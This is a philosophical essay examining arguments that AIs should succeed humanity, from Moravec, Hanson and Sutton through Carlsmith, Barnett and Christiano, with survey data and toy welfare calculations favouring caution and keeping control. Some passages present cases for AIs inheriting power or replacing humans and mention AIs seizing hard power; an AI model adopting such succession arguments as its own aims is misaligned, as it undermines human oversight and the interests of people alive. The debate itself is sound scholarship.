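In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought people had two inheritances, one in their genes and a growing one in their brains, libraries and computers. He argued that once machines could maintain and improve themselves, they could carry on the second inheritance without human genes. In *Robot* (1999), he called such machines "children of our minds" and expected them to share human goals and values.

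In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than "a new generation of children spells the extinction of the previous generation of adults". But the previous generation does die. Its children keep the family and the species going, and it is doubtful whether robots would do that.

Moravec did not always propose treating robots as children. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagined humankind in a long and comfortable retirement, living on taxes from companies that robots run. Voters would keep even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", and engineers would build them to enjoy it. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) was disappointed by the thought of the machines upstaging him, and wanted humans to become "full, unfettered players" alongside them. That wish seems to fit poorly with the comparison to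 children, since parents who are proud of a gifted child don't usually need to become like the child.

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson borrows Moravec's phrase and urges people to free "our artificial descendants" to choose what they will become. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could choose to say of AIs that "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them". Sutton also appeared in Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor interviews, which Faggella presents in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* as part of a project to ask how "we should define and create a worthy successor".

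Faggella's question does not depend on descent, since a mind could be worthy without owing anything to humans. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has asked a similar question about which AIs would be good successors. Moravec had used the phrase "a worthy successor" in 1994, and added that one could equally say humanity had transformed itself. But people would still be there to enjoy the result only if they had transformed themselves, not if machines had replaced them.

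Sutton also thinks that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is inevitable. He argues that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The last step is the least secure, because the most intelligent humans do not run the world, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four steps are right, they are no reason to welcome succession. Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be bad, and says that change should be voluntary. People cannot meaningfully consent to something they cannot refuse, so he can only mean that they should have a say in how it happens.

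### Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson gives a fuller argument in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing causes and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause further things of the same sort.
2. Humans pass on culture as well as genes, and for hundreds of thousands of years culture has driven most of their evolution.
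3. AIs are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they are able to inherit.
4. So AIs are literally descendants of humans.
5. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even different ones.
6. So humans should indulge AIs.

The definition in the first step is very broad. Hanson accepts that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically descendants, though not valuable ones. A novel also counts as a descendant of its author, as do the writers it influences. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most features, most need support, do the least harm to other descendants and are most likely to spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

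AIs might do badly by Hanson's standard of not harming other descendants. AIs that crowded out people's grandchildren would do those grandchildren great harm, so his standards favour AIs that live alongside humans over AIs that replace them. His contrast between descendants and rivals also depends on who is making it. An AI built in 2050 may look like a descendant to someone who is eighty now, but someone who is ten now will be 34 then and may have to compete with it for work and influence.

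Sutton's predictions cast doubt on the claim about inheritance. In *The future of AI*, Sutton expects AIs to stop relying on human data and learn from their own experience. He told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by not using human knowledge. If he is right, AIs will inherit less of human culture as they become more capable. Like bridges, they would still be products of human work, but that isn't enough to make something an heir.

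Even if AIs are descendants in Hanson's sense, it does not follow that people should indulge them. Natural selection explains why most parents love their children, because genes that make parents caring tend to spread through the children they care for. But parents do not love their children in order to spread genes. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick in its nest because the instinct that helps it raise its own young responds to the wrong chick, but that instinct does not give the warbler a stake in the future of cuckoos.

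Treating what selection favours as a reason would also justify too much. Men would have reason to visit as many sperm clinics as possible, as in Bostrom's example, and people would have as much reason to fear rivals as to indulge descendants, since Hanson says both habits evolved. One reader of Hanson's post objected that instinct and tradition have led people to care about biological descendants, and that calling AIs descendants does not extend that care to them. Another said that people seldom value descendants simply as descendants, but are attached to particular people, and to humanity because of traits that humans share.

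Hanson could answer that concern for human descendants is also only an evolved habit. It may be, but a value can be worth keeping whatever its origin. People who care about human descendants but not AIs don't contradict themselves just because one definition of "descendant" covers both. To persuade them, Hanson would need to show that AIs have the features they value their descendants for.

### Comparing AIs with children

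Parents may care about their children for several reasons, which do not always occur together. Comparing AIs only with one's own children would be misleading, because the humans of the distant future also differ from those children.

| | One's own child | A human born in 500 years | An AI trained on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | In body, and often in character | In body, with unknown values | In language and knowledge, perhaps not in feeling |
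| Upbringing | By the parents, for many years | By people not yet born | By a few companies, using many people's writing |
| Bond with particular people | Usually strong | None with anyone now alive | Possible with some users |
| Overlap of lives | Usually decades | None | Yes, if built soon |

Parental love depends less on resemblance than one might expect. Adoptive parents love children they aren't genetically related to, and few people feel parental love for a stranger who looks and talks like them.

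Upbringing seems more important. Moravec wrote that simple machines need the "parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but only a few engineers give it. Most people contribute only some writing that a company collected, usually without asking them. If a woman's old letters helped teach a stranger's child to read, that would not make her the child's parent.

Parents love their children as particular individuals, and a father would not exchange his daughter for a more gifted girl. Some users have become attached to particular chatbots, which may give them a reason to care what happens to those chatbots. It gives them hardly any reason to want AI in general to inherit the Earth, just as loving one's daughter is no reason to want her generation to push everyone else aside.

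AIs built soon will share the world with people now alive, unlike humans born in 500 years. That makes friendship possible, but also rivalry.

In the table, remote human descendants do badly on almost everything except bodily resemblance, so parental love can't directly explain why people care about them. It may explain this indirectly, through a chain in which people love their children, who will love their own children. Psychological continuity can similarly connect a person's earlier and later selves even when they share few direct links. AIs could belong to such a chain if particular people raised and loved particular AIs, and those AIs cared for later ones. Training a model on a large part of the internet does not create such a chain, though nothing shows that one would be impossible.

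Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as part of humanity feels like a choice. People can choose to become parents by adopting, but adoption begins with taking on a particular child and the duties that come with it. And if people may choose or refuse kinship with AIs, that kinship cannot also be the reason they ought to choose it.

Even if AI systems were humanity's children, that would not settle whether they should succeed us. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium that robots, like teenagers, must eventually leave their makers' control, and that it would be cruel never to let them go. Patel replied to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He thought parents should give children sound values such as honesty without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, and Patel answered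 that parents bring up children well without settling that question.

Parents can also let a teenager go partly because one teenager can do only limited damage. Children normally inherit the family house when their parents die or give it to them, and have no right to it while the parents still want to live there. Parenthood more plausibly gives humans a duty to treat AIs well. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If those systems can suffer, treating them as slaves would be unethical whether or not they were anyone's children.

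### Preferring one's own kind

At a birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Scott Alexander retells the story in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The word, usually spelled "speciesist", is modeled on "racist" and means someone who gives a being's interests less weight just because of its species.

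The charge is fair against someone who would ignore an AI's agony because the AI is not human. But a person could give equal weight to equal suffering and still not want humankind to disappear. Most people would refuse to let anyone sterilise their family so that smarter, kinder and happier strangers could take its place, and would not consider their refusal an insult to the strangers. They might welcome slow improvement, with each generation coming from the last and approving of the next.

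Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without humans. If the aliens' reasoning is sound by their own standards, he thought, the only question left is which side one is on. He denied that there was a cosmic point of view from which to measure importance, and he did not claim that humans were important to the universe. He held that human concerns matter to humans because they are human.

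Sutton, by contrast, asks people to set aside being human and "take the point of view of the universe". From that view, he sees the arrival of designed minds as a great transition, comparable to the appearance of stars and of life. If Williams is right, nobody has that point of view, and Sutton is describing his own admiration for a future that other people need not admire.

An obvious objection to Williams is that a racist could also ask which side one is on. Williams answered that racists rarely treat membership of a race as a sufficient reason. They usually add false claims about the other race's character or intelligence, whereas "he is a human being" is an ordinary reason for helping someone. This answer is not wholly convincing, since people have often wrongly treated "she's one of us" as a good reason too. But it does show that people can object to humankind's end without holding false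 beliefs about AIs.

Partiality also has limits. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not steal another child's dinner to do it. Similarly, loyalty to humankind could justify refusing to let AIs replace us, but not treating them cruelly or banning them from ever existing. That loyalty gives AIs no reason to prefer humans, and they might feel the same loyalty to their own kind.

In Alexander's own example, a fleet of advanced aliens, probably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. If humans found a trick that could defeat them, Alexander bets that even Page would want to use it. He doubts that this is speciesist, and says it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and says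 he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force.

Hanson might reply that the aliens are not humanity's descendants. But a mother may defend herself against a grown son who comes to kill her, so descent does not cancel the right to self-defense. A more serious problem is that people would resist a human army just as fiercely, so the alien case can't show whether they prefer humans because they are human.

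To find that out, we can remove the violence and suppose that the aliens settle on Mars and trade fairly while humans gradually stop having children. Alexander seems able to accept a similar outcome. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs fill the galaxy with art, science and squabbling political factions, and the humans either stay on Earth or die out peacefully. He would want the successors to be conscious, separate individuals who care about things like art and philosophy, and he does not think this will happen by default. Someone who still minded humankind's peaceful end, even if the successors met these conditions, would need to appeal to Williams's kind of loyalty or to Cohen's bias towards valuable things that already exist.

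### Drifting values

Hanson also argues from how strange humanity's biological descendants may become. Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson's debates about this argument with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson notes that people no longer worship the old gods or defer to their elders, and that they care more about romance and less about duty to family, changes that would have appalled many ancient people. He expects such changes to continue even without AI, until the values of human descendants are very different from ours. He asks why, if we let that happen, we should object to AIs because their values may differ.

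The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, says Hanson has to answer both the fear that AIs might kill people or seize power and the fear that a future that followed their values might be worthless. Hanson answers partly that AIs will be like us, because companies will design them to fit human jobs and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI could fit smoothly into the human economy without having human values, and the law might stop protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power. He takes the claim about human drift more seriously.

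Hanson's supporters can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we mistakenly created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. Their approval would be poor evidence that we had chosen well, like that of the patient whose surgeon made them grateful for whatever had happened.

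A more useful question is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they had left our values alone. If we could have persuaded Aristotle, who defended slavery, that it was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson does not think reasoning caused most changes in values. On his view, the Greeks might still be horrified even after understanding everything, and then it is hard to see why their restraint should be a model for us.

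Someone who sees the comparison as a demand for consistency could worry less about AI values, as Hanson hopes, or worry more about where human values are going. Carlsmith thinks that if the default human future would be worthless even on reflection, people who care about it have a reason to steer it. Steering it need not involve brainwashing anyone. For example, if a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and somebody diverts it to a button that will create another, they haven't tampered with the first person's mind.

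Carlsmith is still uneasy about such steering, because the distrust behind it tends to spread. In a later essay, he observes that two people with almost the same ethics might want very different things if they had unlimited power, and that someone might not even trust the person they will be next year. In ordinary life, a balance of power means we rarely have to find out what others would do unrestrained. He therefore wants power to remain divided, though he adds that some of those who hold it must also have decent values.

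In another essay, Carlsmith describes a case in which different values do no harm. Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith instead imagines kind, law-abiding humans whose main wish is to fill their own garages and gardens with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. This suggests that much of the objection to the machine is that it kills people and takes their property. But the example leaves open how to judge a future in which the paperclip lovers peacefully came to own nearly everything.

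A reader of Carlsmith's argues that each newborn human slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, but few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. So adding minds with other values need not be bad for those already here. The reader allows that this reasoning does not apply to warlike or united AIs. It also does not apply to AIs replacing humans, since population growth does not require anyone to leave.

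#### Degree, speed and participation

One argument for fearing AI more than drift in human values is that AI values could differ from ours by much more. Grace suggests that biology keeps human values within limits, whereas AIs could value anything. Hanson replies that anthropology shows how flexible people are. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks biological humans have kept something in common throughout their history.

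Hanson uses music as an example. Someone might accept the loss of a song as long as people still liked hip hop, or the loss of hip hop as long as people still liked music. They might even accept the loss of music if something equally complex and skilful replaced it. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. But a person can be unsure where to stop and still know that some futures go too far. Grace mentions a world in which a number in a ledger goes up and nobody experiences anything. Hanson thinks customers will pay for AIs with real experiences, though Grace suspects people might prefer assistants and chauffeurs without any.

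Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he believes it could double every year without outrunning our ability to adapt. If values drift with economic growth, people would then see as much change in ten years as they would in 150 years, or about six generations, at today's rate. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominates the economy. If AIs came to dominate it, "we" might adapt very well while humans failed to.

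People also take part in ordinary drift. They bring up the next generation, quarrel with it and pick up some of its habits, and a new custom fails if nobody will follow it. AIs might replace humans without needing any such cooperation. Sutton is right that most people already have little influence over large events, such as who controls nuclear weapons, but that is a poor reason to give up the influence they still have.

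### Projects that need someone to come after

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on future generations more than they realise. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to old age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discussed P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans are infertile and nobody has been born for decades. The infertility cuts nobody's life short, yet Scheffler thought that here, too, many people would lose confidence in the value of what they were doing. A cancer researcher might see no point in continuing, and even reading or music might seem less worthwhile. If so, the future existence of strangers matters to people in a way that their own survival does not, since they carry on working despite knowing they will die.

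This is a conjecture about how people would react. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that things such as friendship and music could keep their value without any future generations. The conjecture and Frankfurt's reply could each be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

Scheffler's argument favours AI successors only if they could give people someone to work for, and that depends on the project. A mathematician with an unfinished proof may be happy for an AI to complete it and build on it. The cancer researcher wants to save people from a disease that AIs cannot get. Someone who keeps an old liturgy alive may want later worshippers to mean the words, so a perfect record of them would not be enough.

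In a commentary on Scheffler, Seana Shiffrin distinguished preserving the things people value from preserving the practice of valuing. AIs that cared deeply about things of their own could preserve the practice without preserving much of what people value. But they would have to care about something. An archive with no readers would hardly reassure the people in James's novel, and neither would AIs that stored every human book but cared about none of them.

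Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), consider artificial successors as a kind of insurance. They hold that humans have value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If we failed, artificial beings might carry on some of what was valuable. This is much more modest than successionism, because preparing for human extinction doesn't imply wanting it.

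Building AI successors as insurance against human extinction is less attractive if building them makes extinction more likely. Let *p* be the chance that something else will end humankind, and *q* the extra chance that building the successors will do so. Let a human future be worth 1 and a future with only the successors be worth *v*. Without the successors, the expected value is 1 − *p*. With them, assuming that they take over whenever humans die out, it is (1 − *p* − *q*) + (*p* + *q*)*v*. They are worth building only if *v* is greater than *q*/(*p* + *q*).

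If *p* and *q* are both 1 per cent, the successors' future must be worth more than half as much as a human one. If *q* is 4 per cent, it must be worth more than four-fifths as much, but if *q* is only 0.1 per cent, about a tenth is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why the proposal is most attractive for successors that stay switched off, or are too weak to threaten anyone, until humans are gone. The proposal gives little support to racing to build the most powerful AI possible.

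### Why the idea spreads

Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. One guest recalled the host marvelling that theirs was the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain the appeal of such ideas in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and the prospect of extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side, and the last few centuries have taught them to expect good things from technology. Believing that AI will be a worthy heir relieves all this discomfort, because people can then see building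 it as heroic and humanity's loss as progress.

Kulveit thinks that people assemble the belief from existing ideas. Disgust at human cruelty makes humanity's end seem less tragic, and campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals make defending humanity sound like bigotry. Seeing AIs as children makes succession seem natural, and talk of destiny makes resistance seem pointless. Chatbots may help to spread some of these ideas, since people can come to protect those that claim to be conscious or form bonds with users.

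Kulveit believes successionism is false, but he says his account concerns why it spreads, whether or not it is true. A comforting belief can still be true. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about fears for AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about how pessimism about AI spreads.

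His account does give a reason to discount the popularity of successionism among people who build AI, because they might come to believe it whether or not the arguments for it were good. His appendix also warns that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. Comparing AI systems to children encourages this mistake, because people imagine the children they would hope to have.

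## How preferences about replacement bear on the value of a future

Kulveit's explanation of successionism concerns people who build AI, but AI could also replace the billions who don't. Psychologists have asked members of the public how bad human extinction would be. The public's answers are a reasonable place to start, though replacement differs somewhat from extinction because it leaves somebody behind.

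### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In their first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. In their main studies, which adapted a comparison from Parfit, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and the researchers asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who mind extinction mainly because of the deaths will choose the first difference, since 80 per cent is more than the remaining 20, while those who mind losing the whole human future will choose the second, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

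The table shows how many chose the second gap in different versions of the story.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A short text points out the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
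| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The infertility version is the closest to a peaceful replacement, because the catastrophe kills nobody. In Britain, it doubled the share of people who thought that losing the human future was the greater part of what makes extinction bad. In the United States, the rise was small and could have been due to chance. Even without the killing, fewer than half held this view.

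The results from the utopia version suggest that people care how good the future would be. But participants were also told that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. AIs trained on human culture would keep much of that knowledge, and they might be happy too. Some participants may have regretted the lost happiness, whoever would have had it, while others may have wanted humans to have it. The experiment couldn't distinguish these two motives because the alternative to a human future was a future with no one in it.

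People in the first study were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Anyone who thinks happy AIs would make up for the missing humans has to accept something like this claim, but the public seems close to neutral on it.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five later studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved much more of society's resources, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and people said that the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority.

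Other surveys ask about the technology. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, found general opposition to mind uploading among 1,099 American adults, and strong support for bans on developing sentient AIs and AI-enhanced humans. Such bans would block nearly every route to a successor worth caring about. It is unclear how much these views reflect a wish for humankind to continue, because people who favoured caution also tended to see AI as a threat. Answers about catastrophes and bans are a rough substitute for a direct test, which would ask people to compare a human future with one in which humans die out peacefully and thriving AIs follow them.

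### Three ways a preference can count

Suppose a water company plans to flood a valley and move the villagers to better houses elsewhere, but the villagers want to stay. Their wish might matter because people's lives go worse when they don't get what they want. It might matter as evidence, since people who have lived somewhere for decades may know of something good there that the company missed. Or it might matter because the valley is theirs, so the company needs their consent whether or not the move would benefit them.

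A preference can play one of these roles without playing the others. If the villagers refuse only because they wrongly believe that the new town has no school, their refusal is poor evidence about the move. The company should tell them about the school, but it still needs their consent. It also needs their consent if they would be delighted with their new houses within a year, even though they would then have little welfare to lose. If the company put something in the water that made them want to leave, they might suffer less, but their new enthusiasm would be a manufactured endorsement, worthless as evidence and as consent.

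Benefits to other people also matter differently for each role. If a large enough city needs the water, its gain can outweigh the villagers' disappointment. Their evidence is a reason to recheck the figures, however large the city's gain. Whether that gain can override their refusal is a moral question that the figures can't settle. Governments do sometimes force owners to sell their land, but they pay the owners, who go on living somewhere else.

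### Two futures compared

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the role that preferences about replacement play. In future H, humans continue. In future S, the people now alive live out their lives in comfort, and then AIs succeed them. The table gives welfare in billions of units.

| | Existing humans | Those who come later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future H | 100 | 900 (humans) | 1,000 |
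| Future S | 80 | 1,000 (AIs) | 1,080 |

Existing humans have 20 fewer units in S because they want humankind to continue and it doesn't. On a desire theory, the unfulfilled wish itself makes their lives go worse, whereas on an experience theory the loss would have to consist of grief or discouragement.

The total view, a form of the impersonal view that adds up everyone's welfare, favours S by 1,080 to 1,000. Thwarting the wish reduces S's lead from 100 to 80, a loss equal to 2 per cent of H's total. If existing humans had no welfare at all in S, the two totals would be equal, so thwarting a wish could reverse the result only if it made their welfare negative.

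If we count only existing people, we leave out the 900 and the 1,000, and H is better by 100 to 80. The wish accounts for the whole difference, because both futures would score 100 if nobody minded the end of humankind.

Many people probably hold a view in between. Suppose the welfare of later beings counts for a fraction *k* of the welfare of existing people. Then H is worth 100 + 900*k* and S is worth 80 + 1,000*k*, so S is better only if *k* is more than 0.2. Weighting by connectedness would be one way to set *k*, though it would probably give later humans and AIs different fractions. A little partiality towards humans could also favour H. On the total view, H is better if a unit of human welfare counts for 9 per cent more than a unit of AI welfare.

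The AIs' welfare of 1,000 is the most doubtful number in the table. If *p* is the chance that they have any welfare, S is worth 80 + 1,000*p* on average, which is less than 1,000 if *p* is below 92 per cent. That much confidence seems hard to justify now, when nobody has built these minds. But the threshold is high only because these AIs are not much better off in total than the humans they replace. If their total welfare were 10,000, S would be worth more than 1,000 on average whenever *p* was above 9.2 per cent.

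The calculation also assumes that the AIs' welfare can't be negative. Suppose instead that there is a 95 per cent chance their lives are worth 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance they are worth −1,000. Their expected welfare is then 900, which lowers S to 980, below H.

If the wish for humankind to continue is evidence, the table may be missing a value. People may want humankind to continue because its continuing has some value beyond the welfare of its members. That value would belong in H's total, and it would have to be worth more than 80 units to change the result on the total view. A claim to consent doesn't belong in the table, because it limits what anyone may do to bring S about, however good S would be.

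### Wanting to change and accepting replacement

The wish to change does not belong in the table on the side of S, because it is a wish about oneself. That most people want to be different does not mean they would accept being replaced by different beings. The students who wanted to be calmer, for example, would have gained nothing if calmer strangers had taken their place.

In a third future, E, people now alive get the enhancements they want. Their welfare rises to 120, and later generations have 900 as before. The wish to change adds 20 units to E and nothing to S. On the view that counts only existing people, E is better than both other futures. On the total view, S is still better than E, by 1,080 to 1,020, but because of the AIs' welfare rather than anyone's wish to change.

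People also want changes they have chosen, usually in small steps, and most of their goals are modest, such as better study habits. Molouki and Bartels's participants were wary of a change when they did not know its direction. A woman who welcomes a series of small improvements can stop when she has had enough, but being succeeded by an AI is not a step in such a series, and she could not stop it halfway.

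Her wish also does not count as her neighbours' consent. If 99 per cent of people wanted to make way for AIs, roughly 80 million would not have agreed. A majority may set taxes for a minority, but few people think it may vote to end the minority's lives or take away their freedom to have children.

Humankind could also end without a collective decision, if every couple freely chose not to have children. This would violate nobody's rights, and people who never exist cannot complain. But each couple would have agreed only to be childless themselves, and they might all be sorry that humankind was ending, just as drivers who each chose to take the car may all hate the traffic jam. The choice would also be less free if an AI-dominated economy had made raising a child very expensive. A peaceful ending would therefore be much better than a violent one, but humankind would not necessarily have consented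 to it.

### Successors that feel nothing

In the 92 per cent threshold, welfare is something the AIs either have or lack. The philosopher Alexandre Erler considers what they would need in order to have it in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal to create artificial successors as insurance against extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might not be conscious, and Erler grants that this is coherent. If a belief or a memory is just a state with a certain function, an unconscious AI could have both, and could even be psychologically continuous with a particular person. If knowledge and achievement are good for people apart from how they feel, that person could go on having those goods, so people could, paradoxically, survive human extinction.

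He doubts that such survival would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero keep advancing science, morality and culture but nobody is aware of it, and he sees little value in that world.

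If few people would choose the sleepwalker's years, that preference is some evidence that knowledge and achievement are worth little to someone who experiences nothing. The evidence is imperfect because people may be picturing real sleepwalkers, who are clumsy and confused. A novelist might also accept the bargain for the sake of her book, and a desire theorist could say that her life went better for it. But she would probably want other people to read the book, and in Erler's example nobody can.

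Erler calls human extinction "benign" if the individual humans survive as posthumans, and "malignant" if they do not. In a benign extinction, the successors would be people who exist now, so even a view that counted only the welfare of existing people might favour S by a wide margin. The comparison therefore depends on whether people would survive the change, which is what the customer at Walker's kiosk wanted to know.

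He also sees a problem with the insurance itself. A rogue superintelligence that destroyed humanity might also stop the successors from taking over, since they would need computers that it could use itself. Friendly AIs strong enough to protect the successors from it would presumably be strong enough to protect the humans.

### Whose interests Barnett counts

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, is more hopeful about successors that humans did not intend. He thinks that if people failed to give advanced AIs human preferences, a civilisation built by those AIs might still be valuable, although many writers assume it would be nearly worthless. Barnett thinks consciousness may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. An AI's goals might look arbitrary, as a person's desire for a luxury watch does,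 but achieving them might still be satisfying. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if they don't share human preferences exactly.

He then judges such AIs from three moral perspectives, starting with total utilitarianism, which corresponds to the total view of H and S. On this view, he finds it unclear whether making AIs share human preferences does any good. Few humans are total utilitarians. If humans gained vast new resources, they would probably spend most of them on themselves and their families, and they would leave some land wild that could have held data centres full of happy digital minds. AIs with other preferences might produce more welfare than humans would, or less.

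Another perspective gives special weight to preserving the human species. It strongly favours AIs that share human preferences, and it can also favour long delays. Barnett points out that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. He rejects this perspective, partly because he considers it speciesist.

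His remaining perspective counts the people who exist now or soon will. They want to live, so they have good reason to want AIs that share their preferences. But long delays are bad for them, because many would die before AI could help. Barnett finds this perspective and total utilitarianism the most convincing. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive, and that this would not be far worse than their deaths from ageing over the coming decades.

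Barnett separates the species from its present members more sharply than those members do. If people now alive want humankind to continue, anyone who counts their interests has to count that wish. Counting it is not speciesist, just as counting a Welsh speaker's hope that Welsh will survive is not racist. But the wish would count only as much as people care about humankind continuing. Someone dying of old age may well refuse to give up a cure to raise humankind's chance of survival by one percentage point, and people who rank extinction as one issue among several would probably sympathise.

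Barnett's point about the benefits of AI is a more serious challenge to H. Suppose AI medicine is worth 50 units to existing people and they can have it only in S. They would then have 130 units in S and 100 in H, so even a view that counts only existing people would favour S. Supporters of H need the medicine to be available without the successors. It may well be, since Barnett himself expects AIs that share human preferences to improve the lives of people now alive.

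### What a good successor would want

Christiano's best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy was which AIs would be good successors. He thinks people who would be happy with almost any AI successor are picturing AIs as being like the children they raise. He argues that it would be just as accurate to picture them as being like the corporations people create, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe maximising its profits.

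Christiano imagines a procedure, which he calls implausible, for finding a successor that people could reasonably accept. Researchers simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling and suggests applying it here. The researchers would estimate how likely the simulated people would be to let them out if the roles were reversed, and let the simulated people out with that probability.

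One reader replied that the test must not reward generosity alone, because a civilisation that would hand the world to anybody could pass it on to somebody terrible. The reader also thought predicting an alien society might be as hard as making AI safe. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could watch many societies under many conditions and ask some of their members to explain what was going on.

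Nobody is building AI this way, so the test has little direct use. But Christiano's reason for focusing more on what a successor wants than on what it feels applies to any AI. A successor in control of the future will bring about whatever it wants. If people would not be happy for it to get what it wants, they should not count on a great many good lives as a by-product, because nobody would be trying to produce them. Barnett expects more from by-products, since an AI might enjoy making paperclips as people enjoy their watches. Both could be right, because a world of contented paperclip makers could be worth something but much less than one whose rulers wanted its inhabitants to live well. In the comparison above, AIs whose welfare came to less than 920 would be a worse outcome than humans on the total view, even if they were certainly conscious.

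Another reader complained that calling such an AI "unaligned" but good is confusing, because it is good only if its values roughly match ours. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it mistakenly buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges. A good successor might not be trying to do what humans want, so it could be unaligned in this sense. But the reader is right that people can only judge a successor by their own values, and someone who values humankind's continuation will find every candidate lacking in some way.

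### The value of waiting

People who are unsure about a successor have a reason to keep control for now. They could still move from H to S later, but probably never from S back to H. Waiting preserves what economists call option value, and the example can show how much it is worth.

Suppose the chance that the AIs have welfare is 95 per cent. On the total view, choosing S now is worth 80 + 950 = 1,030 on average, so it beats H. But suppose people could first find out whether the AIs have welfare. They would choose S if they do and H if they do not, and the average would be:

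0.95 × 1,080 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 1,076

Waiting is therefore worth 46 units more than choosing S at once, before subtracting the value lost through delay. Even someone who accepts the total view and is nearly sure about AI welfare should wait if the delay loses less than that. This conclusion no longer depends on the 20 units of thwarted wishes, since waiting would still be worth 45 units more without them.

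The calculation assumes that people can find out whether machines are conscious. If that remains as hard to detect as it is now, they might wait a century and learn nothing. It also assumes that the choice will still be theirs, which it may not be if competing companies or countries would make it for them. Delay would also harm people who died before AI could have helped them, as Barnett says. These are stronger reasons to study the question quickly while keeping control than to make an irreversible choice in ignorance.

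### What people would want on reflection

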